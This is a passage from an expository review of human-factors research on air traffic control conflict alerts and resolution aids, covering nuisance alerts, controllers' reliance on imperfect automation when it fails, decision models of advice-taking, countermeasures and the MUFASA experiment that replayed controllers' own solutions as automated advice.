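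Nuisance alerts include not only false alarms but also true alerts about conflicts that the controller is already solving, which explains much of the gap between 45 and 87 percent. Wickens and colleagues asked whether controllers missed true conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues were also concerned about interruptions and extra work, and they urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They based their argument that such alerts dull controllers' responses on research in other fields, such as hospitals and driving. In their own sample, no alert led to a recorded separation error.

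### Why laboratory results differ

In laboratory studies, false alarms reduce compliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots traffic alerts of varying quality while they carried out another task. The pilots complied less as the alerts became more prone to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe still defended a setting that produced four false alarms for every missed event, because it improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. Alerts that missed events appeared to do more harm.

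The difference is probably because working controllers watch the radar continuously and often see a conflict before the program does. Since they have already checked the traffic, they can dismiss a false alarm without becoming less willing to act on a true one. A participant who is busy with a second task has less opportunity to check, and so relies more on past experience of the alert. If this is right, the controllers most at risk of a cry-wolf effect are those who are overloaded or facing a conflict that is hard to visualise.

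Allendoerfer and colleagues also cited research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid that is less than 70 percent reliable. They compared this figure with their own estimate that over 80 percent of alerts were unnecessary. The comparison is valid only if both figures measure the same thing. The program in the 1,000-encounter example is 99 percent reliable over all encounters, including those where it correctly gave no alert, but only 50 percent reliable when it does give one.

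Some alert systems perform much worse than those in the American centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers classified 313 of the 315 alerts as false. Controllers there used other tools to anticipate conflicts, including an accurate conflict probe. Controllers who see this many false alarms can reasonably disregard the short-term alert, but doing so leaves them without a working safety net.

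### Moving the probe to the radar controller's screen

The conflict probe predicts conflicts much further ahead than the short-term alert, so its predictions are more prone to error. The FAA traditionally displayed the probe's warnings only to the radar associate. A radar controller working alone could easily overlook them there, but warnings on the radar display might distract the controller if too many were false. An earlier FAA simulation, *Separation Management (SepMan 2)*, by Zingale, Willems and colleagues (2012), tested different locations and formats for the warnings. According to a later FAA report, it found no significant change in performance when the warnings were added to the radar display.

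That later report, *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), describes an attempt to find out how reliable the probe had to be. Eight experienced controllers each worked a busy sector alone, in 12 runs of 50 minutes. The researchers showed the probe's warnings either only on the associate's screen or on both screens, and used either the existing algorithm or an improved one. They also planned to vary the probe's reliability in five steps, from about 60 to 86 percent of its judgements correct. A software fault left the relevant settings unchanged in every run, and the researchers found out only when they analysed the data. They based most of their analysis on the six conditions that had run roughly as planned. The experiment therefore could not establish a minimum reliability, although controllers accepted a probe less reliable than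 the one in service.

The display's position mattered more than in the earlier work. Controllers used the probe only when its warnings were on the radar display, and they rated it more useful there. In that position, it more than halved the average time controllers took to correct a poor altitude clearance. The experiment's only loss of separation occurred when the warnings were on the associate's screen alone. A controller cleared an aircraft to descend through the levels of two others, although the associate's screen was already showing subdued warnings about both. The short-term alert came 24 seconds later, and the controller said, "Didn't see that."

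Showing the warnings on the radar display also had disadvantages. Expert observers rated controllers lower on awareness of aircraft positions, because the controllers were reacting to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves. Controllers transferred 79 percent of aircraft to the next sector's radio frequency correctly and on time, down from 83 percent. They also agreed more strongly that they had responded to an alert "without question". This may indicate growing reliance on the probe, but the experiment did not test what happens when the probe misses a conflict and the controller has stopped looking.

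Controllers reported many nuisance alerts only when the older algorithm supplied the alerts on the radar display. That was also the only condition in which the display showed the probe's yellow alerts as well as its red ones. The extra nuisance alerts may therefore have come as much from displaying yellow alerts as from the algorithm.

Stated trust hardly changed between conditions. Almost all controllers said they were prepared to trust the probe, even when they complained about nuisance alerts. Subjective workload did not differ significantly either. A measure of blood oxygen in the front of the brain suggested less mental effort with the improved algorithm, but about two-thirds of the sensor readings were missing from the usable runs. With eight participants, small effects would be hard to detect.

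### Resolution tools that controllers could ignore

After a warning, the controller must still find a solution. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, tested a tool that proposed one as soon as the controller began to enter a clearance. Twelve working controllers took part. The advisories did not change their workload or the time and distance that aircraft flew in the sector. Controllers solved potential conflicts quickly with the tool, and most of their ratings were favourable. However, the tool could recommend an altitude that might be free of conflicts but was normally reserved for traffic in the opposite direction, so controllers had to avoid that altitude.

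These results show that controllers liked the tool, but not how often they would choose to use one. NASA recorded how often controllers used optional tools in an August 2012 simulation of Cleveland's airspace, with traffic about 50 percent heavier than actual traffic at the time. Controllers could send instructions by data link to half the aircraft, but had to call the others by voice. Five radar controllers, each responsible for one sector, had two optional tools. One was a menu showing which altitudes were free of conflicts. The other, the auto resolver, calculated a complete solution on request. A controller could ask it to move a particular aircraft, or to try a turn or a change of altitude first.

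In *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, Homola, Morey and colleagues counted 1,073 conflicts displayed to controllers over six 40-minute runs. Controllers used at least one of the conflict resolution tools in 33 percent of these conflicts and the auto resolver in 22 percent. They accepted 118 (46 percent) of the 258 auto resolver solutions the researchers analysed, or about one for every nine conflicts displayed.

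Controllers rejected some solutions because they took more effort to carry out. They rejected 74 percent of solutions for aircraft that needed a voice call, compared with 47 percent for those with a data link. They rejected 75 percent of solutions for aircraft under another controller's responsibility, which required extra coordination, compared with 51 percent for their own aircraft. After rejecting a solution, they most often tried one for the other aircraft in the pair.

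Controllers trusted the auto resolver's solutions despite their low acceptance rate. They rated their confidence in the solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average and requested them as often in the last runs as in the first. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes requested a solution just to see how it would fit the traffic, without firmly intending to use it. The acceptance rate does not separate these requests from those where controllers were dissatisfied with the advice.

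### Who sets the threshold

Tuning an alert means choosing how close, how likely and how imminent a conflict must be before the controller sees a warning. In the FAA's probe, one setting is the size of the box around each aircraft's predicted position, which allows for deviations from the expected path. Another links the timing of a warning to the conflict's likelihood. The older version of this setting displays a conflict 20 minutes ahead if it is certain and 15 minutes ahead if it is 50 percent likely. A version that FAA researchers recommended still displays the certain conflict 20 minutes ahead, but the 50 percent one only about six minutes ahead. Many doubtful conflicts would resolve themselves before they were displayed, but controllers would have less time to plan for the rest.

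A single threshold for everyone is easy to teach and check, but the false-alert rates that Wickens and colleagues found, which ranged from 28 to 58 percent, suggest that it suits some places better than others. Facilities can already adapt the short-term alert locally, for instance by suppressing it in an area set aside for military flying. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted facilities to review regularly where nuisance alerts occur and adjust these zones. They also warned that traffic patterns change with the hour and season, and that a supervisor who activates the wrong zone could switch off alerts that controllers need.

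Individual controllers have less freedom. They can suppress a particular alert by hand, but many are reluctant to because they fear blame if the aircraft later lose separation. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function that would bring the alert back if the danger lasted or became more urgent. The FAA planned to let controllers set the probe's look-ahead time, but Willems and colleagues fixed it at ten minutes for conflicts between aircraft in their experiment.

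Controllers would probably use such freedom differently. In the debriefings after that experiment, five of the eight thought yellow alerts might help for aircraft predicted to pass just outside 5 nm. One wanted a threshold of 5.5 nm, another thought 6 was enough, and a third would have chosen 8. With the prediction errors in the invented example above, an encounter with a true CPA of 7 nm would trigger an alert 16 percent of the time at a threshold of 5.5 nm and 75 percent of the time at 8. The controller who wanted 5.5 nm would find most of the extra alerts a nuisance, while the one who preferred 8 would want them.

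A personal threshold suits the probe better than the short-term alert. The probe helps with planning, and a controller who likes wide margins has good reason to want early notice of close encounters. The short-term alert is meant to catch what the controller has missed. People cannot easily judge how often they miss things, and someone annoyed by false alarms would be tempted to set the threshold too low. Personal settings also complicate handovers, because the controller taking over may not realise which warnings the previous one had turned off.

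NASA's data show why it would be hard to choose between tuning by sector and tuning by person. One controller requested a solution from the auto resolver in 6 percent of conflicts and another in 34 percent. Because each worked a different sector, the gap could reflect the traffic, the controllers' habits or both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give several controllers the same traffic, preferably showing each one the same conflict more than once.

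## Experiments in which the conflict aid fails

Besides giving false alarms, a conflict aid can miss a conflict or give advice that leaves two aircraft too close. Either failure can lead to a loss of separation if the controller depends on the aid. Uncertain wind forecasts are one cause of these failures, according to *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013). Researchers cannot wait for such failures to occur in live traffic, so they build them into simulations.

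In several of these experiments, people did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one. But when the aid failed, they often did worse than people who had never had it.

### Staging a failure

In the standard design, participants manage simulated traffic with an aid that is right most of the time but, without warning, misses a conflict or gives bad advice. The researchers record whether participants notice and how long they take, and compare this with how people handle the same conflict by hand. The comparison matters because some conflicts are hard to see. If 30 percent of people miss a conflict by hand and 35 percent miss it when the aid fails to flag it, the aid accounts for only 5 of those 35 percentage points.

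Researchers also have to decide how often the aid should fail. A single failure is closest to real work with a good aid, but it gives only one result per person. Suppose 8 of 20 people overlook a conflict that their aid misses, and 4 of another 20 overlook it when working by hand. Even if the aid had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. Repeated failures supply more data but teach participants to check the aid. The experiments below use between 1 and 120 failures per person.

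In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), participants worked a busy en-route sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with high automation, including a tool that solved conflicts by changing speeds slightly, then eight minutes with ordinary tools, then eight minutes with high automation that malfunctioned. Because the malfunctions always came last, their effects are hard to separate from those of tiredness or practice.

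### Detection aids that miss conflicts

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share responsibility for decisions. In the first experiment, the detection aid was reliable and improved controllers' performance while reducing their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

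Inexperience cannot explain the result, because the participants were qualified controllers. But the result comes from a single conflict, so it cannot show how often a failing aid would mislead controllers at work, or whether the harm would outweigh the benefits found in the first experiment.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an aid prone to misses with one prone to false alarms. Controllers performed significantly worse on their main task with imperfect automation. They tended to do worse with misses than with false alarms, but the difference was marginal. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots had shown a similar pattern.

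The controllers also felt more confident about working without automation after using the imperfect version than after using the reliable one. They had evidently noticed that the imperfect version was poor, yet their performance still suffered. Telling controllers that an aid makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to protect them from those mistakes.

### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

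Researchers distinguish four stages of the controller's job that an aid can take on: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. The "degree of automation" rises as the aid does more of the work and takes over the later stages.

A higher degree of automation usually makes routine work easier and failures harder to handle. General Aviation News (2009) reported an experiment in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had been using higher levels of it were less able to detect collisions. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found the same general pattern across many fields. Researchers call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

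Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two aids. They trained 204 students to control a simulated sector that typically held eight aircraft. For half the students, the aid coloured every pair of aircraft flying at the same level on converging paths. Some of these pairs would lose separation and others would only come close, so the students had to judge which pairs were in conflict and resolve those conflicts themselves. For the other half, the aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Over three half-hour scenarios, both aids dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and failed on the same six.

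Students whose aid resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with the colouring aid did. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nm in that time. But both groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, and the students with the colouring aid raised more false alarms. No one worked the main scenarios without an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether either aid was worse than none.

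In a related experiment, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and had the automation fail only once (*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*). The table compares each group with the people who had automatic resolution alone.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure |
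|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The people with highlighting alone missed the failure far more often than anyone else, although according to the lumberjack effect they should have coped best. Bowden and colleagues concluded that people over-relied on the colours to direct their attention. An uncoloured pair looks safe if every dangerous pair so far has been coloured.

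This does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues. Their students met six failures and had a chance to learn that an uncoloured pair could still be a conflict, whereas participants in the later experiment met only one failure and had no such chance. Together, the experiments suggest that information aids are safer only if people keep looking beyond what the aid points out.

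There are still good reasons to expect failures to do more harm when a system recommends or takes an action. In the worked conflict between aircraft A and B, if the aid only highlights the pair, the controller still has to judge how close they will pass, choose a turn and issue it, which keeps them practised and aware of the traffic. If the aid instead recommends "turn A right 10 degrees" three minutes before the aircraft would meet, the advice looks sensible because A does need to turn right, but the turn leaves only 3 nm between them. To catch the mistake, the controller must work out the solution independently, which is the effort the aid is meant to save. If the aid acts on its own, nothing prompts the controller to think about the conflict, and they may discover that it has done nothing only when the aircraft are already close.

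*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), which tests a system that advises on avoiding collisions between ships, points out that earlier research on reliability, difficulty and transparency mostly used aids that diagnose a situation, and rarely aids that recommend what to do.

### Imperfect resolution advice

Some of that evidence comes from a series of air traffic simulations by Fitri Trapsilawati, Christopher Wickens and others. In the version of the simulator that Trapsilawati and Chen describe in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA*, a resolution aid proposed a manoeuvre two minutes before a conflict.

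Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, had 24 participants work manually, with a reliable aid and with an unreliable one. Compared with manual control, the aid improved performance and reduced workload in both lighter and heavier traffic, even when it was unreliable. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much, and their performance did not suffer.

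These results are more encouraging than those for detection aids, but an average over a whole session can hide the harm from individual failures. For example, an aid might give good advice on eight of every ten conflicts and bad advice on the other two. If people with the aid solved 95 percent of the conflicts with good advice and 60 percent of those with bad advice, they would solve 88 percent overall. If people working by hand solved 80 percent of both kinds, the aid would raise the average by 8 points but lower performance by 20 points when it failed. Trapsilawati and colleagues also limited their conclusion to aids reliable enough to help.

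*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment on the first failure of a resolution aid. The aid improved performance by 13.7 percent and lowered workload by 46.4 percent compared with manual work, but performance dropped when the aid failed for the first time.

### Complacency, deference and the lost picture

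Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these costs, and each predicts something different.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions that most definitions of complacency share: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. A missed conflict is evidence only of the third. To show complacency, researchers also need evidence of where people looked and a standard for how often they should have looked.

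If complacency is the cause, people should catch fewer failures as an aid becomes more reliable, because they have less reason to check. The same paper cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, although they still did worse than people working manually. The highlighting experiment by Bowden and colleagues also fits this explanation, since the missed pair was on the screen throughout. Eye movements give less support. Rovira and Parasuraman found no differences in how controllers looked at freely manoeuvring aircraft, but this measure leaves out the rest of the traffic.

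Automation bias is deference to the advice itself. Someone may look straight at the relevant aircraft and still trust the machine's advice over the evidence. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an example from outside air traffic control. People without an aid were about 84 percent accurate across all events, while those with an aid that was 88 percent reliable were 89 percent accurate, almost the same as the aid. But the aid also led its users into a new kind of error. On the six events where the aid was wrong, people without it were 97 percent accurate, so the evidence needed for the right answer was available.

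The remaining explanation is that people lose their mental picture of the traffic because they no longer build it themselves. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a dissertation from Texas Tech University, describes this "out-of-the-loop" problem as a reduced ability to work by hand after automation fails. The lower awareness ratings in the FAA's probe simulation are consistent with this explanation. But Trapsilawati and colleagues found no loss of awareness in 2016, and Griffiths and colleagues did not measure it. Losing the picture may well contribute, but these experiments do not show that it is the main cause.

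Griffiths and colleagues paused their simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the aid had missed. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. These results suggest that the danger in this simulation came from having too much to do. They count against one version of the explanation above, in which automation leaves people with so little to do that their attention drifts, because more work should then help them catch failures. However, the researchers relied on students' own ratings and did not vary the workload, so something else could have caused both the high ratings and the failures to resolve conflicts.

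Trust did not consistently predict how well students responded to the aid's failures. When students trusted the aid more than they usually did, they were 1.36 times more likely to catch its next failure. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, each extra point of trust was associated with a response 9.79 seconds slower, with the largest effect among students who already trusted the aid highly. Rising trust may sometimes mean that a person has learned to predict the aid's behaviour, including its mistakes, and sometimes that the person has stopped watching, but a questionnaire cannot easily distinguish the two.

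### What advice does to a decision

Deference is easier to study when participants don't have to search the screen. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) showed participants one pair of aircraft at a time. Both aircraft were at 37,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and participants had eight seconds to decide whether they would lose separation. The CPA was at most 1.5 nm in the conflicts and at least 8.5 nm in the other pairs, so there were no borderline cases.

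The 24 participants, mostly young adults, each made 2,400 decisions over two sessions, half manually and half with an aid that displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside the aircraft. The aid was wrong once in every ten decisions. The researchers matched those cases with manual trials that had the same geometry.

| | By hand | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid was right | 89% | 94% |
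| Accuracy when the aid was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Time for a correct answer when the aid was right | 2.03 seconds | 2.08 seconds |
| Time for a correct answer when the aid was wrong | 2.02 seconds | 2.48 seconds |

When the aid was wrong, participants scored 73 percent. They would have scored zero if they had always followed it and 89 percent if they had ignored it, so they partly deferred to it. Only two aircraft were on the screen, so a failure to scan the traffic can't explain the lower score. The participants who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79.

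When the aid was wrong, correct answers took almost half a second longer than usual. This suggests that people did not simply copy the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest. Copying it on about 18 percent of trials would reduce accuracy to 73 percent when the aid was wrong, but every correct answer would then come from a trial on which the person had ignored the aid, and should take no longer than usual.

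Strickland and colleagues explained the pattern with a model called the linear ballistic accumulator. It treats a decision as a race between two running totals of evidence, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Each total starts at a random point k and rises at a steady rate d, which also varies randomly from trial to trial. The first to reach its threshold b determines the answer. The time a total needs is

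time = (b − k)/d

plus a fixed allowance for seeing the aircraft and pressing a key.

Advice could affect this race by speeding up the total for the answer it recommends, which the researchers call excitation, or by slowing down the total for the opposite answer, which they call inhibition. In an invented example, both totals start at zero and must reach 10 units. Without advice, the correct total rises at 5 units a second and the wrong one at 3. Advice raises or lowers one rate by 1.5 units a second. The table shows how long each total takes to reach 10.

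| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation: correct total | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Excitation: wrong total | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Inhibition: correct total | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Inhibition: wrong total | 3.3 s | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |

Both mechanisms make correct advice helpful and wrong advice harmful, because random variation is more likely to change the winner of a close race. Only excitation makes people faster when the advice is correct, and only inhibition makes their correct answers markedly slower when it is wrong. The participants' response times fit the inhibition pattern. When the researchers fitted the full model, they found both effects, but inhibition was much larger, and the thresholds hardly changed.

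Excitation carries a greater risk of over-reliance than inhibition. Strong enough excitation could push an answer's total to its threshold without any evidence from the aircraft on the screen, so a person could answer without looking at them. Inhibition only holds back one answer, and the person still needs evidence to reach the other. This result is reassuring, but the experiment encouraged participants to be cautious about the advice. The researchers warned them that accepting wrong advice would be substantially worse for them than rejecting correct advice, and the aid was only about as accurate as they were.

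*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared aids that were 75 and 95 percent reliable in a similar task. Participants mostly treated the 75 percent aid as an adviser, but they counted the 95 percent aid's advice directly as evidence, so it could more easily trigger a decision by itself. Participants who did this more also reported more trust, whereas the earlier experiment had found no significant link between trust and how much the advice helped or hindered participants. The more reliable aid also had larger effects on choices and response times. A more reliable aid therefore makes fewer errors, but each error can influence people more.

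People must also learn how reliable an aid is, and they do so slowly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which students classified ships with an aid whose accuracy changed without warning. In one experiment, the aid's accuracy fell from 90 percent to as low as 30 percent for 40 decisions and then recovered. The students' estimates of its accuracy followed such changes with a lag and depended heavily on the most recent outcomes.

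One of the models they compared, the delta rule, produces this kind of behaviour:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much the latest outcome counts. With α = 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 95 percent to 85.5 percent, and ten correct answers in a row bring it back to about 95. If controllers learn similarly, a single failure would make them careful only briefly. They would also be slow to notice a lasting decline, for instance when bad weather makes a resolution aid less accurate.

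### Is it a mistake to rely on a good aid?

Some researchers object to treating every missed failure as a human error. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that models of monitoring assume people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. On that view, checking a highly reliable aid less often can be a sensible use of limited attention.

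A controller who checks the advice of an accurate aid may rarely find a missed conflict. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is a conflict and that checking an encounter takes two seconds. Without an aid, a controller finds a conflict for every 33 minutes of checking. With an aid that catches 99 percent of conflicts, the controller finds a missed conflict for about every 56 hours of checking. Strickland and colleagues point out that if an aid is more accurate than its user, always following it may be the best policy, yet each wrong recommendation that the user accepts would still count as "misuse".

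The results offer some support for relying on the aid. Averaged over all trials, participants were right about 92 percent of the time with the aid, despite occasionally deferring to it, compared with 89 percent by hand and 90 percent for the aid alone.

But accuracy treats all errors as equal. The bonus for each block of 600 decisions with the aid followed this formula:

bonus in dollars = (5/600) × (correct − 9 × wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected − unanswered)

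Always following the aid would have earned nothing, because each of the 60 errors counted nine times as much as one of the 540 correct answers. Participants' average accuracy figures imply a bonus of about $3.11. Had they ignored the aid and kept their manual accuracy, they would have earned about $3.46 while making more errors in total, 66 instead of 49. By this measure they relied on the aid slightly too much. Using the aid as they did would have earned them more than ignoring it if accepting wrong advice had cost less than about 4.6 times as much as rejecting correct advice.

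The main reply to the objection is that missing a conflict is far worse than losing a little time to a check. A controller is also supposed to be a second line of defence. If the aid misses 1 percent of conflicts and a controller working independently misses 10 percent, both miss only one conflict in 1,000. If the controller looks only where the aid points, together they miss one in 100. An independent check therefore cuts missed conflicts tenfold, but the 56 hours show how tedious it would be to keep up by willpower alone.

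A single miss therefore does not show that a controller was careless. But in the experiments, people's errors came to depend on the aid's errors, so a safety assessment that multiplied the two miss rates as if they were independent would underestimate how often both miss a conflict.

### Countermeasures

One remedy is to make the advice easier to check. Trapsilawati's group added a vertical display that shows when an aircraft will reach each point on its route and at what level. With it, a participant could see, for example, that a recommended climb would take one aircraft through another's path. In the 2021 experiment, the display improved awareness of the traffic and reduced workload. When the resolution aid first failed, the display offset the drop in performance by 30 percent. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability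 in Air Traffic Control*, found that the aid and the display helped professional controllers as well as novices, even when the aid was imperfect.

Another remedy is to combine automatic resolution with highlighting, so that a conflict the system fails to resolve still stands out. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people who had both aids detected a failed resolution 23.6 seconds faster than people who had resolution alone. The advantage disappeared when the highlighting failed too, and more people then missed the conflict than with resolution alone. In a real system, both aids might rely on the same prediction of the aircraft's paths. A bad wind forecast could then make both fail at once, so designers would need to keep the two aids' sources of error separate.

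Explaining the advice has worked in other fields. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) tested advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Telling them how confident the system was did not improve accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. Other experiments have found benefits from alarms that indicate how likely a danger is, and the paper suggests this is because participants in those experiments had a second task to do. People with little time to check advice may depend more on a confidence rating, so the negative result may not apply to controllers in busy sectors, who often have little time.

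Some researchers want the automation to adapt to the person's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested with 14 participants, that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. Griffiths and colleagues suggested using changes in workload, fatigue and trust as warning signs, but their own results show that choosing the right ones would be difficult. After the group's earlier experiment, it would have made sense to give people more manual work whenever their trust rose, but in the 2025 experiment, a system that did this would have added work just when students were more likely to catch a failure.

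## The MUFASA experiment: replaying controllers' own solutions

The experiments with failing aids concerned people who follow advice too readily, but controllers can also reject a tool that works. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn suspected that this happens partly because the tool solves conflicts differently from the controller. To test this, they recorded how 16 controllers solved a set of conflicts, then showed them some of their own solutions as if a computer had produced them. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than those of colleagues, but still rejected a quarter of their own.

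### Why controllers reject resolution tools

The usual explanations for rejection are technical: unreliable advice and too many false alarms. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the experiment and its sequels, adds that controllers may also reject a workable solution because it isn't the one they would choose.

Programs typically look for the optimal solution, whereas controllers tend to settle for one that is good enough. Controllers often use rules of thumb, such as turning one aircraft behind the other so that the pair needs little further monitoring. In one simulation, controllers felt that the automation was sometimes "fighting" them over how to solve a conflict. Bolic's study of URET, an American conflict probe, found that controllers thought its warnings often came too late, after they had already seen the conflict. They used URET mainly to replace paper flight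 strips and to amend routes.

EUROCONTROL had already tried to build a tool that solved conflicts as controllers do, the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA). It drew on a library of controllers' strategies and offered a ranked list of solutions. In small tests, controllers liked it overall, but they sometimes doubted that a solution would work and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Controllers in Lisbon favoured turns, while those in Malmö favoured changes of level. CORA modelled controllers as a group, so its solutions would not necessarily match those of any individual controller.

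The designers of another European project, ERASMUS, avoided the problem of acceptance by making the automation's actions too small to notice. Their system adjusted aircraft speeds slightly, more than 15 minutes ahead, and reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80 percent. In a 2011 project plan, Westin and colleagues pointed out that controllers cannot evaluate how such a system works. They wanted to know what happens when the person and the machine outwardly do the same task.

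Their own project, MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), began in 2011 as part of the SESAR programme. Its main aim was to find out whether controllers had a general bias against automation, however well it performed. The researchers developed the concept of strategic conformance for this work. To test it, they needed advice that was certain to match a controller's own solution. No existing algorithm could supply this, so they replayed recordings instead.

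The idea for the MUFASA experiment came from a 1987 experiment by Fuld, Liu and Wickens. Participants were more likely to find fault with automation than with their own performance, even when the "automation" was a disguised replay of their own actions.

### Recording the solutions

The 16 volunteers worked at the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve were en-route controllers, three were finishing their en-route training and one worked in a tower. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, which is little for a group the thesis describes as "experienced".

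Each controller managed a simulated sector 50 nm square, directing aircraft to their exit points and keeping them apart. All the aircraft flew at the same fixed level, so controllers could change only their heading and speed. The simulator ran at four times real speed.

Clicking on an aircraft opened a simplified solution space diagram, which showed the possible headings as a ring. Red segments marked headings that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, and yellow segments marked those that would lead to one in two to five minutes. The controller dragged a line to a new heading or turned the mouse wheel to change speed and then, with no radio, pressed a key to send the instruction.

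In the first week, each controller completed 16 practice runs and 16 recorded runs, each about two minutes long. The recorded runs used only four traffic scenarios, each containing one designed conflict. The researchers rotated every scenario to produce four versions and renamed the entry and exit points. Rotation leaves all distances and crossing angles unchanged, so each controller solved the same four conflicts four times without knowing it. Other aircraft in the sector, some pointing away from their exits, drew attention away from the designed conflict.

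### Turning recordings into advice

Over the next two weeks, the researchers classified the recorded solutions by three features: which aircraft the controller had moved, whether the controller had changed its heading, speed or both, and the direction of the change. For conformal advisories, they used the controller's own solution to the same version of the scenario, and for nonconformal ones, a colleague's solution that differed in at least one of these features.

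Suppose that, in the worked conflict between aircraft A and B, one controller turns A right and another slows B down. The researchers could then use each solution for both purposes:

| | Controller who turned A right | Controller who slowed B down |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal advisory | Turn A right | Slow B down |
| Nonconformal advisory | Slow B down | Turn A right |

The researchers could not always replay a solution exactly. Controllers sometimes moved both aircraft, but the simulator could display advice for only one, so the researchers used the first move. Some recorded solutions also caused a new conflict with a third aircraft, so the researchers could not present them as safe advice. Their rules therefore allowed a conformal advisory to differ from the original in the size of the turn or speed change. A controller would probably not notice the difference between turns of 20 and 25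 degrees.

In the fourth week, the same controllers returned and worked the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. Its advice appeared on the ring in orange, with a beep and a window containing "Accept" and "Reject" buttons. Accepting an advisory carried it out immediately, while rejecting it removed it from the screen and left the controller to find another solution. After each run, controllers rated how difficult the scenario was and how much they agreed with the advisory.

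Besides conformance, the researchers varied the amount of traffic and whether the aid worked by consent or by exception. Busy scenarios had 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and quiet ones had 3 to 8. If a controller did nothing for 15 seconds, the advisory lapsed under consent, but the simulator carried it out under exception. The thesis describes 16 aided runs per controller in one chapter and 32 advisories per controller in another. The reported total of 512 advisories fits the higher number.

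### Why the researchers used replay

Controllers might prefer one real resolution tool to another because of its style, its accuracy or its display. Replay lets researchers vary whether the advice matches a controller's own solution while keeping accuracy and display the same. Every advisory solved its conflict, and the researchers told the controllers so, adding that the solution would not necessarily be the best one. Conformal and nonconformal advice appeared in the same display, with the same buttons and no explanation, at the same point in a given scenario.

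Taking the contrasting advice from a colleague also made it realistic. The researchers were not controllers and worried that any alternative they invented might look strange. A controller could have rejected it for that reason, whether or not it matched their own style.

The method also records what controllers did under time pressure, so it does not depend on their own accounts of how they work. Experts often cannot explain their strategies well, and the outcome of a decision may affect how they remember it.

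All of this depended on the disguise. In the debriefings, controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

### What the controllers accepted

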